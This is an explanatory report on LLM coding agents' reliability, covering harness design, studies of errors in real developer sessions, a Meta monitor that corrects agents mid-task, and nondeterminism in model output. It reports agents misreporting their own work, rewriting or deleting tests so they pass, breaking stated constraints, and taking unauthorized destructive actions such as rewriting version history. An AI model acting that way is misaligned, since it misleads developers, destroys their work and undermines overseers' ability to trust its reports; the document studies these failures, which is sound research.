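# Reliability and error patterns of LLM agents in real work

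## How an agent works and where it has to use judgment

An LLM agent combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with software that lets the model act on a computer. Besides writing text, an agent can open files, run programs, search the web and change documents, and it takes many such steps before returning the work. Agents now do long stretches of programming, research and office work with little supervision, but they also make errors that surprise their users. An agent may solve a difficult programming problem and then ignore a plain instruction, or fail at something it did well the day before. Researchers who work on agent reliability study how often such errors occur, what causes them and whether users can predict them.

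Many of the errors come from choices that the user's instructions leave open. Knowing what the parts of an agent do helps show where those choices occur.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a model working in a harness. The model is a trained language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while people use it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. Writers differ in how they use these terms. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses "agent" for the harness alone and compares the model to a brain and the agent to a body.

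A model can only produce text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests that the harness carries out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool call. The harness then shows the message to the user and waits.

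The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send it everything that should influence the next step. That text and the model's response must fit together in the context window, which gradually fills with file contents and command outputs. Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

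A session is one continuous piece of work between a user and an agent. The harness stores a transcript of the messages, tool calls and results. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, so users put standing instructions in a rules file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads each time. A rules file might explain how to run a project's tests or list folders that the agent should leave alone. In Claude Code, the contents of this file reach the model as a message in the conversation, according to Anthropic's glossary for the product. The rules are therefore more text for the model to take into account, and the file does not enforce them. Enforcing a rule requires something like a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically at a set point, whatever the model produces.

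Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Higher effort produces more intermediate text and deeper reasoning, but is slower and more expensive.

### One task from request to report

For example, a small web shop might have 212 automated tests for its code. Each test runs one part of the shop and compares the result with an expected value. One test puts goods worth exactly €50 in a basket and checks that shipping is free. It fails because the shop charges €4.90. The owner opens a coding agent and types, "The shipping test is failing. Please fix it." The rules file explains how to run the tests and format code, but contains nothing about shipping prices.

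The first steps are routine. Anthropic lists a typical sequence for a request like this: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Here the agent runs the tests, and 211 pass and one fails. It searches the code and finds the function that calculates shipping. The function drops the charge only if the total is greater than 50, so a basket of exactly €50 is still charged for shipping.

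The agent now has to judge which other files to read, if any, because the instructions don't settle this. Anthropic advises users to leave the choice to the agent, which is reasonable, since a user who already knew the relevant lines would need much less help. Reading everything is seldom practical because it takes time and fills the context window. But suppose the project's version history includes a note that a colleague changed the condition last month from "50 or more" to "more than 50" to match a new shipping policy. An agent that reads the history will conclude that the test is out of date, but one that reads only the test and the function will see what looks like a common mistake in the code and have no particular reason to doubt it.

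The main thing the agent has to decide is whether the test or the code is wrong, and "fix it" could mean changing either. The test will pass if the agent changes one character in the function or updates the expected price in the test. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, reports that an agent declared its own tests wrong and rewrote them seven times in a single build. Zilberfeld also points out that the code and the test may both be wrong, or that the test may not run the relevant code at all.

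The agent could ask the owner. In the loop that Bolin describes, a question stops the work just as a final answer does, because the model produces a message without a tool call. The work resumes only when the user replies, which can waste hours. Lynch started a long task before going to bed and found the next morning that the agent had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a git branch, which is a label for a separate line of changes. A question about shipping prices is more worth asking, since a wrong guess would charge customers the wrong amount, but it would be hard to write a general rule that tells the two questions apart.

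In Claude Code's manual permission mode, the agent needs approval before it edits a file or runs a shell command. The shop's owner would then see the edit in advance, but would still have to notice that it was based on a misreading of the shipping policy.

Suppose the agent has read the history and corrects the test. While searching, it also found an outdated banner on the basket page that still promises free shipping from €50. Correcting the banner would be helpful, but it would also change a page that customers see, and the owner asked only for a test repair. Neither the request nor the rules file specifies how far the task extends. The agent could leave the banner alone and mention it. Most owners would probably want this, though some would be irritated at having to send a second request for a one-word change.

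After the edit, all 212 tests pass, and the agent has to decide whether it can stop. Anthropic recommends giving an agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise the agent alone decides when the work is finished. The shop's test suite does not cover the banner, and the agent has not opened the shop in a browser to see what a customer would see. An agent can nearly always check more, so it has to stop without being certain.

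Then the agent writes its report. "I fixed the shipping test and all tests pass" would be true, but it would also be true if the agent had restored the old shipping policy in the code. A nearly identical sentence would be true if the agent had deleted the test, leaving 211 tests. It would be more useful to report that the agent changed the test because the policy changed last month, and that the banner still shows the old threshold. What the agent includes matters because users often look at little else. Zilberfeld, who works in software testing, admits to looking at the end results and usually not going back to the logs.

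### Errors of execution and errors of judgment

An agent makes an execution error when it carries out a step incorrectly, for example by writing a malformed command or trying to open a file under the wrong name. It makes a judgment error when it chooses a bad step, however well it carries that step out. An example is deleting a failing test when the owner wanted working software.

Most execution errors are easy to detect. A malformed command produces an error message, the harness adds the message to the context, and the model can try again with a corrected version. The user may never hear about the error. But some errors produce no message. For example, a search for a misspelled function name runs normally and returns nothing, just as it would if the function did not exist.

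Deleting the test produces no error message. The command is valid, the file disappears, and the next test run shows only passes, so every signal that a monitoring program could easily read indicates success. Detecting the error requires knowing why the owner wanted the test, and the project's files may not contain that information. The owner could prevent this error with a hook that blocks the deletion of test files, but the hook would also block the removal of obsolete tests, and it would miss an agent that kept the file and loosened the expected value. Such automatic checks work for bad choices that somebody has foreseen. A second model could review the changes more flexibly, but its verdict would also be a judgment and could be wrong.

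Zilberfeld accepts only the test run as proof. It gives a plain pass or fail, whereas the user can't see the agent assess the code and the test, and that assessment might come out differently on another day. A failure shows that something is wrong somewhere, but a pass shows only that the code met the test's conditions, which may be the wrong ones. One of Zilberfeld's tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, but it turned out never to run the race.

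### Average success and reliability

Two agents with the same average success can be very different to work with. Suppose each completes 90 of every 100 tasks. One fails at every task that involves the shop's database and succeeds at everything else, so its user does the ten database tasks by hand and delegates the other ninety. The other fails at ten tasks that nobody can identify in advance, so its user has to check the results of all 100.

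Suppose each task takes a person 30 minutes to do and 10 minutes to check. Without an agent, the hundred tasks take 50 hours. With the predictable agent, the person spends 5 hours on the ten known exceptions. With the unpredictable agent, the person spends almost 17 hours checking and another 5 redoing the failures, or nearly 22 hours, assuming the checks catch every failure. If checking took as long as doing the work, the person would spend more time with the unpredictable agent than without an agent.

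Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that average scores hide this difference. The averages also count a harmless formatting mistake and a deleted file as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a separate property and propose formal measures of its parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in wording or surroundings, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but may be unacceptable when its output is final.

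They also take a stronger principle from aviation and nuclear engineering, that a system which fails in expected ways is better than one which fails rarely but unpredictably. This probably goes too far as a rule for all work. If a failure is easy to notice and undo, such as a typing error on an internal page, most users would sensibly choose the agent that fails less often. The principle is more convincing when failures are serious or go unnoticed, as errors of judgment often do.

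### What agents can do in late 2026

Even capable systems make these errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

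EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's figures for October. Working without human help, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, to 25% for tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Differences this large help a user decide what to delegate, although failures within each category may still be hard to predict.

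Agents are still weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially, while performance on tasks that require judgment lagged behind coding. In one of the harder tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

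## The errors developers correct most often

Success rates like OpenAI's measure how often agents finish a task, but not what goes wrong when they don't. They also reflect little of ordinary programming, where developers add and change requests as they see what the agent produces. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories (shared folders that each hold a project's code and its history).

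### How Tang and colleagues counted errors

All the sessions came from developers who made their transcripts public. SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories alongside a project's code, supplied 14,789 of them, covering September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early release of a Stanford dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*.

Tang and colleagues counted an error only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation. Their data therefore leaves out a lot, such as broken rules that nobody complained about, but the person who knew what the work was for decided what counted as an error.

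GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded every error it found, with quotations from the transcript. It had to read whole sessions because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only next to an instruction in the third. This produced 29,896 records. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each record and kept only 16,118, or 54%. More than half of the rejected records made claims that could not be confirmed or ruled out from the transcript, for example that the agent never ran a command, when it might have done so outside the log. In most of the others, the model had marked as an error something the developer had accepted. The second pass needed detailed instructions to catch these. With a shorter prompt, it kept more records, but 27 of 30 extra records that the researchers checked were wrong.

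Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine errors. They also read 30 full sessions to see what the model had missed, and rated its coverage 1.77 on average, on a scale where 2 means it missed nothing. The labels on the records are less reliable. On 100 records for which the experts had agreed on labels, the model's labels matched theirs 84% of the time for the form of the error, 72% for its cause, and 64% for its severity. The experts themselves agreed on the cause in only 65% of cases before discussing them. The figures for forms of error are therefore more reliable than those for cause or severity.

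### Seven forms of error

The table gives each form's share of the 16,118 errors overall, for agents inside a code editor, and for agents on the command line. About 30% of the errors have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form of error | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
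| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosing a technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issuing a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Agents break both small and large constraints. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, but the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required.

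The category is somewhat broader than its name suggests. In the example Tang and colleagues chose to represent it, an agent configuring a cloud service destroyed a store of user accounts, and its next changes would have deleted the store again. The published record quotes no earlier rule against this. The case counts as a violation because the agent should have inferred the rule from the first loss. That is a fair criticism of the agent, but it means that some of the 38% are violations of expectations that developers had not given as instructions.

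Agents that misread a request usually chose a meaning the words allowed. For example, one developer asked whether a page could be paginated, and the agent built infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the reader scrolls down. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

When agents misreported their work, they usually claimed success too early. One developer asked an agent to check again that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got a database error because a required column did not exist.

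Faulty code is the most familiar kind of error. In one session, an agent added a test that expected a function to return the year 1961, but the function returned 1936, so the test failed when the developer ran it. A wrong diagnosis can waste more time because it sends the developer looking in the wrong place. When one website failed to build, the error messages listed the files responsible. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed an outdated configuration. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors.

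Agents that went beyond the request often treated a question as an order. In one example, a developer asked why the second slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, although the developer wanted to keep them wide. Malformed commands were the rarest of these errors. In one example, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command program, did not accept. The agent separated the commands after the developer passed on the error message.

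### What the transcripts show about causes

Tang and colleagues also assigned each error one or two causes. The most common cause, assigned to 36.49% of errors and about three quarters of broken constraints, is that the agent did not follow a clear instruction. This rules out a vague instruction but doesn't explain why the agent broke a clear one. Similarly, the usual cause given for going beyond the request is that the agent expanded its scope, which largely restates the error.

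Other labels are more informative. The developer's instruction was ambiguous or incomplete in 15.36% of cases, and in 44% of misread requests. In 11.11% of cases, the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project, which was the most common cause of wrong diagnoses. Agents lost track of earlier decisions in 4.30% of cases, for example by returning to a design the developer had already replaced. In another 2.44%, the agent's default habits overrode a stated preference, as when a developer asked for a minimal script and the agent added checks for data that had already passed validation. If these labels are roughly right, clearer requests could prevent about 15% of the errors developers complain about.

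The model could not determine a cause for 26.85% of the errors. The share was close to half each for faulty code and false reports. A transcript can show that an agent reported success and the feature then failed, but it often doesn't show what the project's files contained at the time or what the agent was able to check.

### Damage and repair

In 90.50% of cases, the errors only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust in the agent. In another 8.44%, they did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had acted without authorization. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it.

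Eleven cases in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, but this figure is uncertain because severity was the label the model got wrong most often. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, serious damage stayed below 2% of errors, a much looser limit than 0.07%. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers watching the agents often stopped an error before it spread, and this protection weakens when agents work for hours unattended.

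Only 1,504 of the errors (9.33%) have a visible resolution in the transcript. The agent fixed the error after the developer objected in 91.49% of these cases, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. The self-correction figure leaves out bugs that agents found and fixed before anyone complained, because an error entered the data only if a developer had objected to it or corrected it. It therefore can't show how often agents notice their own mistakes. The low takeover figure is also doubtful, because a developer who gives up and edits the file by hand has little reason to mention it.

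### Editors and the command line

Some agents, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, work inside the developer's code editor. Others, such as Claude Code and Codex, mainly take requests typed into a terminal and do more of the work out of sight. Tang and colleagues found about one error in every eight developer messages (0.132 per message) in editor sessions and one in every twenty (0.051) in command-line sessions. Developers tend to hand over larger pieces of work at the command line, so a single message may cover far more steps, and the lower rate doesn't mean the command line is safer.

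The mix of errors also differed between the command line and editors. Broken constraints made up about half of the errors on the command line and a third of those in editors, while faulty code was nearly three times as common in editors. Of the damaging errors, 7.82% of those on the command line affected external systems such as cloud services, compared with 1.60% in editors.

Part of this could come from differences between the data sources, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison within SpecStory alone. The differences were in the same direction, though the two main ones, in broken constraints and faulty code, were smaller. This comparison still can't separate the effect of the setting from the effects of the agent or the task. About 70% of the editor sessions have no record of which agent was used, and a developer who wants to deploy a website may be more likely to open a terminal.

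### Trends from February 2025 to April 2026

Errors per developer message fell over these fifteen months. Broken constraints and false reports grew as a share of all errors, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of errors even as they become less frequent. Suppose developers objected to 10 errors per 100 messages in the first month and 5 in the last, and the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%. Broken constraints would still have fallen from 3 per 100 messages to 2.25. Developers would see fewer errors of every common kind, but more of the remaining errors, proportionally, would involve an agent ignoring what they had said.

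The evidence is stronger for the rise in the share of broken constraints than for the rise in the share of false reports. Command-line sessions became more common late in the period, and both errors make up a larger share there, so this change alone would raise both shares. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, the share of broken constraints still rose significantly in each. The share of false reports also rose in each, but those increases could be due to chance. The move to the command line may also account for some of the fall in the overall rate, since sessions there have fewer errors per message. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honest reporting, but they cannot test this with their data.

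### Why errors recur in the next session

Errors also clustered in consecutive sessions. The probability that a session had an error was 0.519 if the previous session in the same repository had at least one, and 0.336 if it had none.

Trouble may carry over from one session to the next. The new session starts without the earlier conversation, but a misunderstanding could remain in the project, for example in confusing code or a misleading note that the first agent left in the rules file. The same pattern could also appear if nothing carried over and some projects were harder than others.

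To see how, suppose that half of all sessions belong to easy projects, where 20% of sessions have an error, and half to hard projects, where 62% do. Within each project, every session is independent of the one before. Take 1,000 sessions of each kind:

- The easy projects have 200 sessions with an error, and another error follows 40 of them. The hard projects have 620, and another error follows about 384. Together that is 424 out of 820, or 52%.
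- The easy projects have 800 sessions without an error, and an error follows 160 of them. The hard projects have 380, and an error follows about 236. Together that is 396 out of 1,180, or 34%.

These figures almost exactly match the published ones. A session with an error is more likely to belong to a hard project, and so is the session after it.

Demanding users can also raise the error count, because an error counts only when somebody objects. A developer who complains about small things will have more sessions with errors than a tolerant colleague who gets the same work from the agent. Baumann and colleagues found signs that both the user and the kind of work affect how often developers object. They classified users' behavior in each session, for example as correcting the agent precisely or leaving the details to it, and a user's most common type matched 74.5% of that user's sessions on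 average. Developers objected after 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, compared with roughly 46% of prompts overall.

One result from Tang and colleagues could also reflect lasting differences between projects. Among pairs of neighboring sessions that both had errors, a malformed command was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had one, the strongest recurrence of any form of error. A developer who uses PowerShell today will probably use it tomorrow, and an agent that tends to get its commands wrong will do so again. To find out whether errors carry over from one session to the next, researchers would have to compare sessions after an error with the usual rate for the same project and user, but the published figures pool all projects.

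### How much agent-written code developers keep

SWE-chat kept growing after Tang and colleagues took their copy. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, all from developers who had installed a logging tool called Entire. Entire links each session to the developer's commits, the changes saved to the project's permanent history, so Baumann and colleagues could compare what agents wrote with what developers kept.

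Of the lines that agents produced, 59.4% survived into a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the remainder. In the April version of the dataset, only 44.3% survived. Better agents may explain some of the increase, but the number of repositories also more than tripled between the two versions, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

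Survival is an imperfect measure of quality because a developer may delete working code when the plan changes, or keep bad code without reading it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where the developer and the agent shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the first group. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher survival rate might reflect better-aimed code or less careful review.

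In Claude Code sessions, they also found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. That is about half of all prompts, while Tang and colleagues found one error in about twenty command-line messages. The gap is mostly due to different definitions. The 50% is a rate of objections rather than errors, and Baumann and colleagues included cases where users changed their minds, such as deciding halfway through to skip the tests. They also classified each message separately, whereas Tang and colleagues could combine several complaints about one problem into a single error and dropped weakly supported records. In addition, the small model that classified messages for SWE-chat matched the human labels only 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection.

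Most sessions still ended reasonably well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored at least 50. Sessions with frequent objections can still score well because users often keep correcting the agent until the result is acceptable. But the logging tool saves a session only when it leads to a commit, so the dataset misses sessions that developers abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

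### Errors and automatic correction at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent that thousands of developers at Meta use inside their editor. They began with sessions that users had marked with a "Dislike" and identified four common misbehaviors. They then used models to look for these misbehaviors in 42,920 transcripts from five weeks of normal use, whether or not the user had complained.

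They found at least one of the four problems in about 29% of transcripts. The agent did not follow instructions in 16%, repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7%, and got stuck in a loop in 5%. Tool failures were far more common than developers' complaints would suggest. Tang and colleagues recorded about 460 malformed commands, which can have affected at most about 2% of the sessions they studied. Meta's agent has more than a thousand internal tools, which may explain part of the difference. Developers also have little reason to complain about a failed command if the agent eventually gets the work done.

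The mix of errors differed between models. The agent ignored instructions in 13.19% of transcripts with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 18.69% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Loops were more common with Opus, at 3.59% compared with 2.18%, and tool failures were about equally common. Engineers may have given the two models different work, which could explain some of these differences.

Wink is a system for correcting these misbehaviors while the agent is still working. Every few steps, a second model reads the transcript so far. If it detects one of the four misbehaviors, the harness adds advice to the agent's context, for example to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The engineer does not see this advice.

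The agent recovered 90.93% of the time in sessions with a single correction and 79.07% of the time in sessions with several. Another model judged recovery, counting an agent as recovered if the problem did not return in the next 15 steps and the work moved forward. These rates don't show how much the advice helped, because some agents would have recovered anyway, as Nanda and colleagues saw when the advice arrived late.

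In a 15-day controlled comparison, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic and off for the other half. With Wink, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without it. The agent also used 5.3% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. In a separate test, Wink found a misbehavior in 15.14% of its checks when it gave advice, compared with 18.61% when it only monitored the agent. So the correction works, but it reduces engineers' workload much less than a 90% recovery rate suggests. About 70% of transcripts had no detected misbehavior to correct, and engineers also step in for reasons outside the four categories.

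Wink's categories leave out two of the most common errors in the other data, incorrect code and overstated reports, so 29% is not a total error rate either.

### Errors that nobody reports

Tang and colleagues count an error only if a developer objects to it, SWE-chat covers only work that led to a commit, and Wink detects only four kinds of misbehavior. All three therefore miss many errors that developers fix without comment. Developers can often correct a wrong line in an editor faster than they can describe it, but when an agent ignores a rule, the natural response is to repeat the rule. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data therefore covers broken constraints more fully than small coding errors, so part of the gap between 38% and 18% may come from which errors developers choose to mention.

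Errors that nobody notices are a more serious gap, and people miss errors more easily than they expect. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and many were highly confident that the work was fine. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misinterpreted it.

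Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to estimate this gap for chatbots. A model reviewed 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many of these conversations consisted of a single question, which left the user no chance to react, but the share was still 50% in longer ones. Coding agents may differ, since users may notice a crashed program more readily than a wrong fact. But if users didn't mention half of the errors in coding sessions, the true number would be twice the number they complained about.

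Reviewers can find some of these errors by comparing an agent's claims with the evidence in its transcript. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce did this for sessions from SWE-chat and found severe overstatements of success in 1.8% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much higher share of false reports among developers' complaints, because Transluce counted sessions and included only blatant or consequential cases, while Tang and colleagues counted complaints of any size. Transluce's method can detect errors that the user didn't object to, but not defects that left no evidence in the transcript.

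Developers discover other errors only after the session. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents in which people lost control of a coding agent, and in 16 of them the person noticed only after the damage. Yan chose well-documented cases, so these figures don't measure how common such incidents are. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code changes after developers accepted them into a project. Developers undid 10.5% of 267 changes by Claude Code within 90 days, a rate not measurably different from that for human-written changes. Some of those reversals will have been unrelated to errors, and a faulty change that nobody traced or bothered to undo would still count as a success.

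## Why the same task succeeds on one run and fails on the next

Each session that Tang and colleagues studied happened only once, so their data can't show whether the agent would have repeated its error if the developer had started over. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task several times from the same starting point. Agents often succeed on some of these runs and fail on others, even though the model's weights stay the same.

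### How a model chooses its next word

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then usually picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate this with a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. For simplicity, they treat each possible action as a single token. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to passing the case to a person, 1.0 to asking a question, and −1.0 to refusing. The probability of an action with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature setting.

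| Temperature | Look up order | Pass to a person | Ask a question | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Two runs would choose the same action 47% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 76% of the time at 0.5.

A low temperature makes runs more alike, but the most probable token can still be wrong, and always choosing it can make text repetitive. Rabanser and colleagues also note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

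The random picks come from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Someone who controls the model, the software and the hardware can repeat a run exactly by reusing the seed. Commercial services that accept a seed may promise only to try to reproduce the run, because they keep changing the systems behind the model.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to changes in server load.

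Computers round these scores to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

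Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's calculations can add numbers in a different order when the server's workload changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, which is larger at busy times, and users can't see or control this load. To stay fast, the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. Many engineers had assumed that the order of addition varied because thousands of small calculations run at once and finish unpredictably, but the lab found that these calculations normally add their numbers in a fixed order for a given workload.

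To measure the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

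The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a speed test with a smaller model.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could slow every other request in its batch and reduce the server's total output by 56%. This may be why companies have mostly used the method for debugging and verification. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version that keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token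 as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. If other models give similar results, speed will no longer be much of a reason to accept this variation.

Answers can also vary for reasons other than batch size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined requests sent one at a time, so that no other user's request could affect them. Answers could still differ depending on whether the server reused saved calculations for the beginning of the prompt or redid them. Saving those calculations is especially useful for agents, because the harness resends the prompt at every step with new text added. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

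Rounding matters more when a model writes a lot before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the effect was strongest in reasoning models, where small differences in early tokens led to different chains of reasoning and affected accuracy.

Repeatable output would help engineers reproduce an error and find its cause. It would help ordinary users less, because they rarely send exactly the same prompt twice. If the files have changed or the user words the request a little differently, the model may take different steps even if every calculation is repeatable. An agent on a repeatable system will also repeat any mistake each time it receives the same prompt.

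### How one token can change the rest of a run

Each token becomes part of the text that the model uses to choose the next one, so two runs that differ once tend to keep differing. Suppose two runs have a 99.9% chance of matching at each token, provided they have matched so far. The chance that they are still identical is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000.

Most of these differences are harmless changes in wording, but some change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that searches a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" in another. Both searches run without an error, but they return different lists of customers, and everything the agent does next depends on the list it received.

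An agent fixing the web shop's failing shipping test could go wrong in the same way. Reading the version history and opening the shipping function are both sensible first steps, and the agent might be about equally likely to take either. A run that starts with the history corrects the test, but one that starts with the function may wrongly change the code. The tests pass either way, so nothing later in the run is likely to reveal the error.

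Runs that diverge can also converge again. If an agent guesses wrong at first and a test fails, the error message may lead it to the same solution as a run that guessed correctly. Variation is therefore most harmful when the agent's choices get no clear feedback, as is common with errors of judgment. Longer runs contain more of these choices and give errors more time to accumulate.

Some differences between runs start outside the model. A web page may have changed, a tool may have responded too slowly, or a colleague may have edited a file. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent these changes. To find where two runs diverged, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording every tool call and result as well as the final answer, and replaying the recorded results when retesting the agent.

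### Measuring consistency

Researchers have several measures of how much runs vary. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds on a particular task, and assume the runs are independent.

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k.
- **Outcome consistency** is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

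To get a score for a whole set of tasks, researchers calculate the measure for each task and take the average.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly, and both succeed 80% of the time on average. The first always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run.

| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
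| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Which agent is better depends on the work. If the user can easily recognize a correct result, the second agent is more useful, because a few attempts will almost certainly produce one. Rerunning the first agent wouldn't help with the two tasks it can't do. But if the job has to be done every night without supervision, the second agent will succeed five nights in a row only a third of the time.

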